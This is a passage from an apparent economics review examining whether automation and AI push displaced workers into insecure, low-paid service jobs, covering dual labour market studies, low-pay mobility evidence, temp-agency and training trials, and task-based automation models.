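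Piore's scheme already described women's careers poorly, and the results for women hardly fit the theory at all. In 1988, Friedberg, Lang and Dickens applied the method to men and women together. Meyer and Mukerjee (2007) report in *Investigating Dual Labor Market Theory for Women* that the method put more than 95 per cent of women over 30 in the secondary sector, and that Friedberg and her colleagues concluded that the theory did not describe women's work.

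Meyer and Mukerjee repeated the test on 2,445 working women, mostly in their late twenties and early thirties, using 1992 data that recorded their actual work histories. Two wage equations again fitted better than one, with about 86 per cent of the women in a high-wage sector and 9 per cent in a low-wage one. But each year with the same employer raised pay by 5.6 per cent in the low-wage sector, compared with 2 per cent in the high-wage one. Schooling also raised pay strongly for Black women in the low-wage sector, but had no detectable effect for white women there. Jobs that pay more the longer someone stays do not fit Doeringer and Piore's description of secondary work. Support for their theory therefore requires both that two equations fit better than one and that the two sectors resemble the ones it describes.

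### Sorting people by job stability

Ahn and colleagues sorted people by their movements in and out of work, without using wages. They used more than 10 million individual histories from the Current Population Survey, the official American household survey, for 1980 to 2021. People answer the survey for four months, have eight months off and then answer it for another four.

They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers an unobserved condition from a sequence of observed signals. The hidden condition is a person's segment of the labour market and whether they are employed, short-term unemployed, long-term unemployed or outside the labour force. The signals are 29 possible survey answers. Each segment has its own monthly probabilities of moving between employment, unemployment and being outside the labour force. The model estimates which segment's probabilities best explain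 each person's answers.

The model gives someone who reports ordinary employment in all eight interviews a 99.7 per cent probability of being in the primary segment. Another person may also have a job at every interview but say in six of them that it is part-time for economic reasons, which usually means that full-time hours were not available. The model gives this person a probability of almost 100 per cent of being in the secondary segment, because people who give that answer often go on to lose or leave their jobs.

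Ahn and colleagues added a third, "tertiary" segment for people who seldom work or look for work, many of them older. The averages for the whole period differ enormously:

| | Primary | Secondary | Tertiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population aged 16 and over | 54.5% | 13.8% | 31.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 2.1% | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| Employed people still employed a month later | 97.9% | 84.9% | 71.7% |
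| Employed people unemployed a month later | 0.8% | 7.6% | 2.0% |
| Employed people outside the labour force a month later | 1.3% | 7.5% | 26.4% |

If these monthly rates held steady, an employed primary worker would have about a 78 per cent chance of being in work at every monthly count for the next year, and an employed secondary worker about a 14 per cent chance. The average rate of job loss is therefore a poor estimate of almost any worker's risk. The secondary segment contains 12 per cent of the employed but more than 60 per cent of the unemployed.

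Some of this contrast comes from the set-up. Ahn and colleagues required primary workers' monthly chance of staying employed to be at least five percentage points higher than other workers', but the estimated gap is 13 points, so the rule did not create most of it. They also chose the number of segments. Three fitted better than two, and far better than a single market in which everyone faces the same probabilities. Neither comparison tests the gradual range from good to bad that Cain thought likely, and a three-segment model would sort workers into three groups even if that range existed.

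The sizes of the segments changed little in four decades. The primary share rose until about 2000 as more women took up steady work, then slipped as the population aged, but both changes were offset mainly by the tertiary share. Among people aged 25 to 54, about one in eight is in the secondary segment, a share that has risen slowly from one generation to the next. Secondary work also became somewhat less precarious, as the monthly risk of going from a job into unemployment fell from about 10 to 5 per cent. Computers spread through offices and factories during the same decades. If automation had pushed large numbers of people from steady into unstable work, the secondary share should have grown noticeably, unless something else offset the effect.

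Sex, age, education, race and ethnicity together account for only 5 per cent of the variation in people's estimated probability of being in the secondary segment. Black people are about 6 percentage points more likely to be in it than comparable white people, and people under 25 are about 6 points more likely than those aged 25 to 54. One secondary worker in five has a college degree. The unexplained variation could mean that similar people end up in very different jobs, as the dual theorists believed, but it could equally reflect differences the survey does not record, such as health, ability or how much someone wants to work all year. Ahn and colleagues leave the question open, and suggest that the value people put on time away from work may be part of the answer.

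### Steady work at low pay

This method sorts people by how steadily they work rather than sorting jobs by their pay and prospects, so its "primary" segment is much broader than the primary jobs of Doeringer and Piore. As expected, the median primary worker earns 6 per cent more an hour than the median for all workers, and the median secondary worker earns 32 per cent less. Secondary workers also get a smaller return from each year of schooling (5 per cent against 6.4 per cent) and from experience, but both returns are well above zero.

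Pay in the two segments overlaps considerably, however. A quarter of secondary workers earn at least 8 per cent more than the overall median. More than a tenth of primary workers earn less than two-thirds of the median, the usual threshold for low pay. Because the primary segment has about 84 per cent of all jobs, it contains more low-paid workers than the secondary segment.

The 14 per cent figure is therefore a poor count of bad jobs, and a stable figure does not show that automation did not affect job quality. A bookkeeper who loses her job, is unemployed for a month and then works as a cleaner for ten years at half the pay would probably count as primary for most of that time. A well-paid film technician who is out of work between productions could easily count as secondary. The segments can help show whether automation made employment less secure, but its effects on pay and promotion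 need separate evidence.

The segments also don't show how long people stay in unstable work, because Ahn and colleagues assumed that nobody changes segment during the 16 months between the first and last interviews. The age pattern suggests a good deal of movement over longer periods, since people under 25 make up a third of the secondary segment and the share of people in the primary segment rises steeply in the early twenties. The secondary share falls little in mid-career, which could mean either that the same people stay in that segment for decades or that others keep replacing those who leave.

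## Whether low-paid jobs lead to better ones

A job has prospects if the person in it can expect to earn more later. Pay can rise the longer the worker stays, the employer can promote the worker, or the worker can move to an employer or occupation that pays more. Researchers can in principle measure how often each of these happens, and also how often workers lose their jobs, which makes all three less likely.

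Two hypothetical jobs both pay 500 a week. In the first, pay rises by 2 per cent a year, and the worker has a 10 per cent chance each year of a promotion worth 25 per cent more. In the second, pay rises by 0.5 per cent a year and nobody gets promoted. The expected yearly gain in the first job is therefore 4.5 per cent. After ten years at those rates, the first worker earns about 55 per cent more than at the start and the second about 5 per cent more.

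Few data sets record promotions, so most studies only check whether people who were low-paid at one date are still low-paid at a later one. The results range from very discouraging to fairly encouraging, largely because the studies cover different groups of people and define leaving low pay differently.

### How many people leave

Gabe, Abel and Florida (2018), in *Can Low-Wage Workers Find Better Jobs?*, ranked American occupations by pay, working hours, health insurance and prestige, and treated the bottom quarter as low-wage jobs. Using surveys from 2011 to 2017, they compared people's main occupation in one year with their situation up to 12 months later. Of the workers in low-wage jobs, only 5.2 per cent had moved to a better occupation, while 6.7 per cent had become unemployed and 10.6 per cent had left the labour force, even though the economy was expanding. The study counted only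 changes of occupation, so a cashier who moved to a much better-paid cashier job at another shop did not count as having found a better job.

Studies that follow pay give higher figures. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the household survey that Dickens and Lang used, about 42 per cent of workers aged 25 to 54 who entered low-wage work between 1968 and 2014 earned more than two-thirds of the median within two years, and about 63 per cent did so within six years. The six-year share was nearly 5 percentage points lower in 2001–14 than in 1986–2000. These figures include anyone who crossed the threshold even once, however slightly, and some of those workers later fell back below it.

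*The Great Escape?* (D'Arcy and Finch, 2017) applied a stricter test to British employees who were low-paid in 2006. Workers counted as having escaped only if they earned more than two-thirds of the median hourly wage in each of the last three years of the decade.

| Outcome by 2016 | Share | Average years in employment | Average hourly pay over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped | 17% | 8.3 | £10.35 |
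| Cycled: higher pay at some point, but not lasting | 48% | 5.9 | £9.40 |
| Stuck: low-paid in every year observed | 25% | 4.5 | £6.90 |
| No longer an employee in the data | 11% | – | – |

The low-pay threshold in 2016 was £8.07 an hour, so the people who cycled made real gains for part of the decade. Members of the "stuck" group were in employment for fewer than half of the ten years on average, and the group could include someone who held two low-paid jobs and then stopped working. The Resolution Foundation's *One in four low paid workers escaped low pay* summarises an earlier British study that covered only people who had stayed in employment for most of the decade. A quarter of them escaped low pay and just 12 per cent were stuck throughout.

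The American and British figures also differ because the American ones follow people who have just become low-paid, while the British ones start with everybody who is low-paid in a given year. Suppose 100 people enter low pay every year. Eighty have a 50 per cent chance of leaving in any year, and the other 20 have a 5 per cent chance. Of each year's entrants, 41 leave within a year. Most leave within a few years, but the slow leavers accumulate until they make up 400 of the 560 people who are low-paid at any time. Only 100 of the 560, or 18 per cent, leave in a year.

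A clerk who has just lost a good job resembles someone newly entering low-paid work, so the more optimistic figures are the better guide to that case if the clerk's chances are like those of other entrants. They may differ, because age matters a good deal. Schack, Meekes and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Wage Work and Labour Market Policies*, used administrative records from Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal and the United Kingdom to follow private-sector workers over five years. Wages grew fastest for the lowest-paid workers. After allowing for age, sex, industry and other characteristics, annual wage growth was between 1.5 and 5.8 percentage points higher for workers on less than 70 per cent of the median wage than for those above the median, although the Danish estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. Among the low-paid, people in their twenties gained more than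 those aged 30 to 49, and people over 50 gained less. Women gained less than men in all six countries.

Low-paid workers' wages can grow faster than the median and still be low. A worker on 60 per cent of the median whose pay grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the median reaches about 66 per cent after five years, still just under the usual low-pay threshold. Some of the growth is also recovery from an unusually bad year. The wage figures cover only people who had jobs at both dates, and low-paid workers were generally more likely than median earners to no longer hold any job covered by the sample.

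Careers look more varied over a longer period. Kang (2026), in *Pathways to Progress*, followed Americans who had been low-paid at least once between the ages of 25 and 56, and found seven typical paths. Some people were low-paid briefly early on and then had steady wage growth, while others stayed in low-wage jobs for most of their careers. Another group started in better-paid work and saw their wages decline later in life. This would be expected if automation pushed experienced workers into lower-paid jobs, but Kang's analysis does not establish why their wages fell.

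### Ways out

People seem to improve their pay more by leaving a low-paid job than by staying in it. In the American panel data, moving to an occupation that needed quite different skills raised the chance of escaping low pay as much as seven years' experience in the same occupation did. D'Arcy and Finch found that British workers who stayed in hotels and catering were less likely to escape low pay than similar workers elsewhere, and that people who switched from part-time to full-time work were more likely to escape it.

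Moving can help because some firms pay more than others for the same worker. Schack and colleagues used changes in pay when workers switched employers to split wages into a part that people carry from job to job and a part that depends on the firm. For those on less than 70 per cent of the median, the firm part accounted for about half as much of their low pay as the worker part. Roughly half of the firm part came from being in a low-paying industry and half from being in a low-paying firm within it. The worker part reflects more than ability. If every employer discriminates against someone, that person loses pay at every firm, so the loss counts towards the worker part.

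Workers' chances of leaving low pay also depend on the kind of low-paid job they have. In the American panel, about half of those who started in low-end service work had escaped low pay within six years, compared with 73 per cent of those who started in clerical and similar jobs. Gabe and colleagues found that administrative support, sales and truck driving were important routes out of low-wage occupations. Some of this office work is routine, so automating it could both displace clerks and remove a route to better jobs for people already in bad ones, though neither study tested this.

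### Whether the job is to blame

Having a low-paid job may itself make a person more likely to be low-paid later, by teaching them little, leaving them no time to look for another job, or putting off later employers. Economists call this state dependence. Alternatively, people with few qualifications, poor health or heavy duties at home may be more likely to take such jobs and would have had poor prospects anyway.

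The two explanations can produce the same figures. In the example of the 100 entrants, 41 per cent leave in the first year. By the sixth year, 18 remain, nearly all of them slow leavers, and only 11 per cent of those leave. Each person's chance of leaving stays the same throughout, but the falling rate makes it look as though low pay gradually traps people.

Schack and colleagues review several studies that try to separate the effect of low-paid work itself from differences between the workers who do it. Clark and Kanellopoulos studied men in 12 European countries between 1994 and 2001. In every country they found state dependence, meaning that being low-paid itself made later low pay more likely, but they concluded that differences between workers explained most of the persistence. In Britain, Stewart found that low-paid workers had almost as poor a chance of later employment as the unemployed.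 Cai and colleagues, also using British data, found that low-paid workers were more likely to be low-paid later than similar people on higher pay, but more likely to reach higher pay than if they had been out of work.

These last two effects are compatible, because a low-paid job can be worse for a career than a good job and still be better than unemployment. A laid-off bookkeeper who is offered cleaning work is probably choosing between that and a longer search, which might lead to another bookkeeping job or to no job at all.

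### Temporary work in Detroit

The debate over whether low-paid jobs lead to better ones or hold workers back has been fiercest about temporary agencies, which employ workers and hire them out to other firms. Supporters say agencies take on people whom other employers would reject, and an assignment gives them experience and contacts. Critics say the jobs are too short to teach much and take up time that people could spend looking for better work.

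Agency workers may differ from other workers in skill and motivation, so a simple comparison of the two groups cannot show whether agency work leads to better jobs. *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?* (Autor and Houseman, 2010) avoids this problem by using Detroit's welfare-to-work programme, in which the city paid non-profit contractors to find jobs for welfare recipients. In districts with several contractors, the programme office assigned new clients to them in rotation, so each contractor received a similar mix of people. But the contractors differed in how often they placed clients with temporary agencies rather than directly with employers.

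To illustrate the method, suppose two contractors have similar clients and place equally many with agencies, but the first places 30 in every 100 directly with employers and the second places 20. If the first contractor's clients later earn an average of $50 more a quarter, that is $5,000 more per 100 clients. Provided that the contractors do not affect earnings in some other way, the ten extra direct placements must account for the difference, at $500 a quarter each.

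Autor and Houseman applied this reasoning to about 37,000 spells in the programme between 1999 and 2003. They compared each kind of placement with no placement, over a period of seven quarters that began in the second quarter after entry:

| Effect of the placement | Simple comparison | Using the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct job: quarterly earnings | +$514 | +$493 |
| Agency job: quarterly earnings | +$407 | −$235 |
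| Direct job: chance of employment | +14 points | +15 points |
| Agency job: chance of employment | +13 points | −3 points |

The apparent benefit of agency jobs disappears when the estimates use the rotation, although these jobs look nearly as good as direct ones in the simple comparison. The two negative estimates are imprecise, so agency jobs may have done no harm, but the results rule out all but a trivial gain in earnings. Direct jobs helped mostly because they lasted or led to other lasting jobs. Agency placements at first led to more agency work, which took the place of direct employment.

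Contractors could also have differed in other ways, such as how well they trained people. Autor and Houseman found that the contractors spent little on anything except finding jobs, and a statistical test detected no effect of the contractors beyond the jobs they placed people in. A more serious limit is that the estimates apply only to people whose kind of job depended on which contractor they got. Someone who would have found agency work without a contractor's help might well benefit from that work.

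Nearly all the earlier American and European studies that Autor and Houseman list concluded that agency jobs help workers, or are at least better than unemployment. Autor and Houseman's own simple comparison gives a similar result, so the Detroit sample was not obviously unusual. Either the earlier methods did not fully account for differences between workers, or agency jobs help the average person who takes one but not the people the Detroit contractors steered into them. The European result could also be correct for Europe, if strict dismissal rules lead employers there to use temporary jobs as trials for permanent ones.

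The direct jobs in Detroit went to the same poor and mostly low-skilled people and helped them, so the results do not support the idea that any low-paid job is a trap. But the improvement was modest in absolute terms. These jobs led to more steady work, but hardly to primary jobs. Clients without a placement earned about 990 dollars a quarter on average, counting those who earned nothing, and a direct placement raised the average to roughly 1,500. The gains also began to fade after the fifth quarter.

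### Graduates in jobs that need no degree

The same question applies to graduates who are underemployed, meaning that they work in jobs that do not normally require a degree. The Burning Glass Institute and Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Talent Disrupted* (2024) used online career histories to follow Americans whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. Of these, 52 per cent were underemployed one year after graduating and 45 per cent were underemployed after ten years.

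That small decline conceals movement in both directions. Of those who were underemployed after one year, 73 per cent were underemployed after ten, compared with 21 per cent of those who had started in a graduate job. In a class of 100, about 38 would therefore be underemployed at both dates and another 10 would have slipped down in between. (This makes 48, not 45, so the figures probably do not all cover exactly the same people.)

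Graduates' first jobs were closely related to their later ones. Among graduates who started in jobs that required no more than a high-school education, 20 per cent of office and administrative workers had reached a graduate job five years after graduating, compared with 10 per cent of food service workers and 4 per cent of cleaning and grounds maintenance workers.

Graduates with weaker skills, fewer contacts or a less marketable subject are more likely to start in a bad job and also more likely to be in one later, so the first job may not be the cause of the later one. Underemployment was much lower for computer scientists and engineers than for graduates in general business subjects. The odds of underemployment were about half as high for former interns as for other graduates, even after adjustments for sex, race and type of college. But employers choose their interns, and may choose students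 who would have done well anyway. To isolate the effect of the first job, researchers would need something like the Detroit rotation, with similar graduates getting different first jobs by chance.

The figures also exclude the approximately 38 per cent of American graduates who go on to an advanced degree, which is one of the main ways out of underemployment. Among those who were underemployed after their first degree and then completed an advanced one, only 11 per cent were still underemployed a year later. Including them would make underemployment look less permanent.

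A high rate of underemployment among graduates is not new. Jaison Abel of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who co-wrote the study of low-wage occupations, said in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *More Than Half Of Recent 4-Year College Grads Are Underemployed* that about a third of all graduates are underemployed at any point in the business cycle. He put the usual rate for recent graduates at about 43 per cent. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors are working retail* (Gioino, 2026) reports a rate of 42 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, even though entry-level hiring has fallen since 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI. The average has barely changed, so it gives no sign of a general slide into non-graduate work, though graduates in some subjects may be doing worse.

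### Whether training opens a way up

The dual theorists expected little from training. Randomised trials have since tested programmes that train low-wage workers for a particular sector, such as information technology or health care, in consultation with its employers. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed these trials and found lasting earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. A worker earning 500 a week would then earn 560 to 670. If the low-pay threshold were 600 a week, only the larger gain would lift that worker out of low pay.

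Places were assigned at random, so differences in ability or motivation cannot explain these gains. Katz and colleagues found that one programme, WorkAdvance, raised earnings by getting people into better-paid occupations and industries. This counts against the dual theorists' pessimism about training but fits their view that many people in bad jobs are capable of better ones. It also fits human capital theory, since the participants had learned new skills.

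WorkAdvance enrolled 2,564 people in Tulsa, New York City and northeast Ohio between 2011 and 2013. It aimed at jobs with identifiable career paths, according to *Long-Term Effects of a Sectorial Advancement Strategy* (2020), by the research organisation MDRC. Schaberg and Greenberg (2019) report in *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* that three years of data had already shown effects lasting beyond the second year, and in some cases growing after it. This growth suggests that some participants had reached jobs with prospects rather than just receiving a one-off pay rise.

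These programmes screen applicants, and the trials compare only people who passed. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the programmes would affect the people they turn away, who may have the fewest other options. The results also leave open whether retraining works for displaced workers, who often have long experience in another occupation.

A trial also cannot easily detect losses to people outside it. If 100 trainees get technician jobs that would otherwise have gone to 100 other applicants, the trial records a large gain even though the number of good jobs has not changed. If employers had been unable to fill those jobs, the economy gains too. The outcome depends on how many good jobs there are, so a programme that works for a few thousand people could do much less for a few million.

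Minimum wages reduce low pay more directly, but they don't seem to improve workers' prospects much. Schack and colleagues compared France, the Netherlands, Portugal and the United Kingdom over time. They found that when the minimum wage was 10 percentage points higher relative to the median, the share of workers earning less than 70 per cent of the median was about 7 points lower. They found no clear link between the minimum wage and how fast low-paid workers' wages grew afterwards or how often those workers changed employers, though with only 46 observations they could easily have missed a modest one.

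## How automating routine tasks could push workers into service jobs

A firm that replaces clerks with software saves money, which the firm or its customers will spend on something else. That spending could create any kind of work, so it is not obvious why automation should lead to more cleaning or catering jobs in particular. Economists who expect this reason that machines can do some tasks much more easily than others, and that people who lose one kind of work can do only some of the other kinds.

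### Three kinds of task

Autor and colleagues divided tasks into routine and non-routine ones, and also into manual and cognitive ones. This gives four groups, for which they predicted different effects of computers:

| Tasks | Examples | Predicted effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller work | Replace many workers |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace many workers |
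| Non-routine cognitive | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people | Make workers more productive |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect either way |

Later work usually merges the two routine groups and calls the other two "abstract" and "manual". "Manual" here covers only non-routine tasks, so an assembly worker's job counts as routine rather than manual, even though she uses her hands all day.

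In the 2003 model, computers can fully replace people in routine tasks, so pay for those tasks falls in line with the price of computing. Cheaper routine work also makes non-routine work more valuable. For example, a quick literature search improves a lawyer's research. If each kind of task accounts for half of production, a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing raises non-routine pay by about 2 per cent relative to routine pay, and some routine workers switch to non-routine tasks.

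In this model, workers who leave routine tasks move up because abstract tasks are the only alternative. The model leaves out manual tasks, on which computers were expected to have little effect, and assumes that everyone can do some abstract work. A bookkeeper who cannot easily become a lawyer or a manager might instead consider manual work, such as a service job.

### The Autor and Dorn model

David Autor and David Dorn added those options in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013). In their model, people consume goods and services. Making goods takes abstract work, which only highly educated workers do, and routine work, which less-educated workers or computers can do. Services take only manual work. "Goods" has to be read broadly, since so much routine work is done in offices.

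Less-educated workers choose between routine work and manual service work. They are all equally good at service work, but some are better than others at routine work. Suppose service work pays 500 a week, and routine work also pays 500 to someone of standard ability. A clerk with 1.1 times the standard ability earns 550, and one with 1.8 times earns 900. If computers push the standard routine rate down to 400 while service pay rises to 520, the first clerk could earn only 440 in the office, so she moves to service work and earns 30 less than before. The second stays and earns 720. If the routine rate later drops to 250 and service pay reaches 550, the second clerk moves too, and ends up 350 a week worse off than at the start, even though service pay has risen throughout.

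Without constants for efficiency, production in the model looks like this:

goods = A^(1−β) × R^β, where R = (L^μ + K^μ)^(1/μ)

services = M

- A is abstract labour, L is routine labour and M is manual labour.
- K is computer capital, whose price falls steadily.
- β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of routine tasks in making goods.
- μ, also between 0 and 1, measures how easily computers replace routine workers. The usual measure, the elasticity of substitution, is 1/(1 − μ).
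- σ is the elasticity of substitution in consumption, which measures how readily consumers swap services for goods when services become more expensive.

### When labour flows into services

As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, until computers do nearly all the routine work. If nobody has changed jobs yet, further growth in K then has three effects:

- The quantity of goods available to consumers grows in proportion to K^β.
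- Service pay, measured in goods, grows in proportion to K^(β/σ).
- The standard rate for routine work changes in proportion to K^(β−μ).

Service pay rises because the supply of goods grows while the supply of services does not, so consumers will give up more goods for each service. They will give up a lot if σ is low, meaning that goods are a poor substitute for services. Computers affect the pay rate for routine work in two opposing ways. They make routine tasks abundant, which lowers the rate, but they also give each remaining routine worker more equipment, which raises it. The second effect is weaker when μ is higher.

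Workers move towards services if service pay outgrows the routine rate, so β/σ must be greater than β − μ. Dividing both sides by β gives Autor and Dorn's long-run condition:

1/σ > (β − μ)/β

The condition compares consumption with production because less-educated workers can sell their labour to consumers or to goods producers, and both have an alternative. A goods producer can buy a computer instead, and a consumer can buy a good instead of a service, such as a frozen meal instead of a restaurant dinner. Workers move to whichever buyer has the poorer substitute for their labour, after an adjustment for how much routine work matters in making goods. In the limit, the share of less-educated workers in services approaches 100 per cent if the condition holds and zero if the inequality is reversed.

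Suppose β is 0.6 and the price of computers falls by three-quarters. In the long-run version of the model, firms then use 32 times as much computer capital, and consumers have eight times as many goods. The outcome for workers depends on the two kinds of substitution:

| | Computers replace workers easily | Computers replace workers less easily | Less easily, and goods replace services easily |
|---|---|---|---|
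| μ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| σ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/σ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (β − μ)/β | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Routine rate multiplied by | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Service pay multiplied by | 8 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Labour moves towards | Services | Services | Goods |

Workers move into services in the first two cases, but only in the first are they pushed in the ordinary sense, because computers halve the pay rate for routine work. In the second, routine workers would be four times better off if they stayed, but they leave because service work pays even more. In the third, consumers are content with more goods, so service pay lags behind and workers move back to routine work.

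The value of σ therefore matters. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) uses an elasticity of 0.2 between the output of different industries, taken from earlier research. If the elasticity between goods and personal services were also close to 0.2, 1/σ would be about 5 and the condition would hold easily, because its right-hand side is always below 1. This is an inference, because dividing the economy into industries is different from dividing it into goods and personal services.

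### Why service pay can rise

In the model, an inflow of displaced workers holds back service pay. In the first case in the table, if the number of service workers doubled, their pay would rise fourfold instead of eightfold. It would still rise, even though they produce no more per hour than before, because consumers have many more goods to exchange for each hour of service. Live performance becomes relatively more expensive over time for the same reason.

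Professionals' pay for abstract work rises in line with goods output, so whether service workers' pay keeps up depends on σ. Before any workers move into services, service pay grows as fast as professional pay if σ is 1, faster if σ is lower and more slowly if it is higher. With the production figures in the middle column, workers move into services whenever σ is below 1.5. If σ were 1.2, for example, service employment would grow, but service workers' pay would fall behind professionals' pay.

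The model can thus produce both job polarisation and rising pay at the bottom. But rising pay in service occupations is no evidence that the people who moved into them ended up better off. In the example, the second clerk lost 350 a week while average service pay went up.

The model also has no division between primary and secondary jobs. Everyone earns what their work is worth to an employer, no one is unemployed, and a worker changes jobs only when the new job pays more than the old one now would. If clerks' pay includes a wage rent, a dismissed clerk loses more than the model implies, even if her ability at routine work was ordinary. The long-run condition describes the end of a process, when computers do nearly all routine work, but not how quickly that point is reached. Service employment need not rise in every decade before then.

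### Competition for the remaining tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework treats production as a large set of tasks, without singling out services. Each task is done by capital or by whichever group of workers can do it most cheaply. The groups differ by education, sex, age and other characteristics. Automation moves some tasks from a group to capital.

If groups cannot take over one another's tasks, a small amount of automation changes a group's wage as follows:

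% change in wage = (% change in output − % of tasks lost) ÷ λ

Here λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Higher output raises demand for every group's work, while lost tasks lower only the wage of the group that loses them.

Suppose clerical workers receive 20 per cent of national income, other workers 40 per cent and capital 40 per cent. Automation takes over 5 per cent of the clerks' tasks and makes those tasks 30 per cent cheaper, and λ is 1. The saving for the whole economy is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.3 per cent. Output grows by more, about 2.2 per cent, because firms also add machinery to do the automated tasks. Clerks' wages fall by about 2.8 per cent (2.2 − 5), other workers' wages rise by about 2.2 per cent, and the average wage rises by about 0.5 per cent. If software is only slightly cheaper than the clerks it replaces, clerks still lose those tasks, but there is little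 extra output to offset the effect on their wages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then let groups of workers compete for tasks. Clerks whose wages have fallen become cheaper to hire for tasks that other people do, such as serving in shops. As employers give them some of those tasks, shop workers' pay falls too, which makes shop workers cheaper to hire for other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects. They combine all the rounds of these effects in a table called the propagation matrix, in which each entry measures how much one group's displacement affects another group's pay. They assume that the effect is stronger between groups that work in similar occupations and industries, or that have similar education and ages.

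Clerks lose less when they can turn to other tasks, but they then compete with people whose work no machine can do, and those people lose as well. Accounting software could therefore lower a cleaner's pay even if the cleaner never works with a former bookkeeper.

The two accounts of service pay differ mainly in emphasis. Autor and Dorn stress that consumers want more services as goods become plentiful, while Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that more people compete for the remaining work. Both can happen at once. If service employment grows and pay rises, extra demand is probably the stronger force. If employment grows but pay falls, extra competition probably is. This is only a rough guide, because pay also depends on unions, minimum wages and migration.

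### Leaving work instead

*Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2016) extends the Autor and Dorn model by letting people choose not to work. In this version, people first compare their expected earnings with how much they value their time outside paid work. Those who decide to work then learn how good they are at routine tasks and choose between routine and manual jobs. The model omits abstract jobs because the groups that account for most of the decline in routine employment rarely hold them.

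In the simplest case, automation lowers pay for routine work but does not directly affect the value of manual work. Some workers therefore switch to manual jobs, which increases service employment. Pay for manual work stays the same or falls as they arrive. Because the expected reward for working drops, more people also stay out of work.

When some routine workers stop working, the rest have less reason to move into service jobs, because having fewer people in routine jobs props up routine pay. How many move and how many stop working depends on how sharply service pay falls as more people take service jobs. Suppose ten routine workers could each earn 500 a week in service work, and one would rather stay at home at that wage. If demand for services is strong and pay holds at 500, nine take service jobs. If their arrival pushes pay down to 450, perhaps only seven do, and a few existing service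 workers may stop working too.

Cortes and colleagues found it hard to build a model in which automation caused both a large shift into manual jobs and a large fall in employment. If automation makes manual work more valuable, as in Autor and Dorn's account, more people move into it but fewer leave employment. If it makes manual work less valuable, fewer people move into it, and some versions of the model even shift workers towards routine jobs. With a realistic amount of automation, no version reproduced the full changes in the United States after 1989, so they concluded that automation alone was responsible for a fairly small part of them.

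People who leave work do not fit the claim that automation pushes workers into secondary jobs, though they may be worse off than those who move into such jobs. If many displaced workers have given up looking for work, the number in service jobs understates the harm. All these models also compare conditions before and after automation and leave out the time in between. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that real workers may be unemployed for a while because a new job is hard to find, their skills don't fit, or wages are slow to fall.

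### When AI does non-routine office work

AI systems do not need written rules, so they can take on some of the office work that Autor and colleagues classed as non-routine. Tax consulting, the subject of *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), now fits the old categories poorly. Much of the work is structured and repetitive, but it also involves interpreting legal language, which once prevented software from doing it.

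Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework needs the least revision, because its reasoning about lost tasks, cost savings and competition applies to any task. To measure past automation, they assumed that only routine tasks could be automated, but they said that AI would probably change which tasks can be automated.

Autor and Dorn's model assumes that capital replaces only routine labour, so professionals always gain when computers get cheaper. If AI does abstract work as well, the output of goods still grows and consumers still want more services, but professionals may also be looking for other work. In the first case in the table, service pay would only double from its starting level if there were four times as many service workers. A large inflow of former office workers could therefore cancel much of the rise in service pay that the original model predicts. This is an inference from the model's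 equations, which Autor and Dorn did not write with AI in mind.

Newer exposure indices suggest that AI also puts different workers at risk than earlier automation did. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) finds that earlier automation was concentrated in occupations with high manual and low cognitive demands, while AI mostly affects occupations with low manual and high cognitive demands. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of dual labour markets in developing economies, cites evidence that an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15 per cent on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced and less skilled. AI may therefore complement some of the workers it could in principle replace.

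Most of these people have more to lose than a bookkeeper, because more of them hold primary jobs. But a laid-off analyst will probably look for other office work before considering a kitchen job. If she takes an administrator's post, the administrator may end up in a shop, and someone who would have had the shop job may end up cleaning. With ripple effects like these, the person who moved into service work would probably not be the one whose tasks AI took over. A survey of laid-off professionals could then find few of them in service jobs even though AI had increased the number of people doing such work.

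Economic models rely on assumptions about how easily workers can change tasks. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, covers the two extremes. By default, workers can switch at once to any task that machines cannot yet do, and in the alternative version they stay with the kind of task they started in. Displaced workers could also move into public services. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a fixed number of workers divided between private production and publicly financed services. If displaced workers became care assistants in public services, whether their contracts were secure or casual would depend largely on public budgets and employment policy.

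### How safe service jobs are from machines

All the accounts of a move into service work assume that machines cannot do that work as cheaply as people. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides work into intelligence and physical work instead of routine and non-routine tasks. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* defines the intelligence sector as whatever people can do remotely by processing information alone. AI in that sector can expand very quickly, while machines, buildings and human labour cannot.

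In their model, AI therefore takes over intelligence tasks first and pushes people towards physical work. The intelligence and physical sectors need each other, so extra AI becomes less and less useful when physical work is the bottleneck. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026), wages can fall only if the share of workers in the intelligence sector shrinks, and even then higher output may keep them up. In the main simulation, wages rise and then fall. According to Stull's *How might AI shape the future of work?* (2025), they rise again if AI keeps expanding once automation is widespread.

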